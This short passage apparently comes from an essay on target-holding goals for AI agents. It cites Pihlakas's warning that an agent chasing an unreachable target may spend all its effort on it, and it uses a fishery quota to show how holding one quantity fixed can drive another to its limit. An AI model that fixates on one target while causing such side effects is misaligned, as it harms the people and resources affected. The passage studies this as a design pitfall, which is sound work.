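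A target can also become impossible to reach, and somebody then has to decide when to give it up. Pihlakas warns that an agent might otherwise spend all its effort on that target, because it would always be the furthest from being met.

Choosing which quantity to hold steady matters as much as choosing its level. An agent that holds one quantity at a target may push another toward its limit. Fishers did this when they took a fixed quota of 100 tons a year while the stock shrank. An agent that held the stock at 600 tons would have had to let the catch vary.
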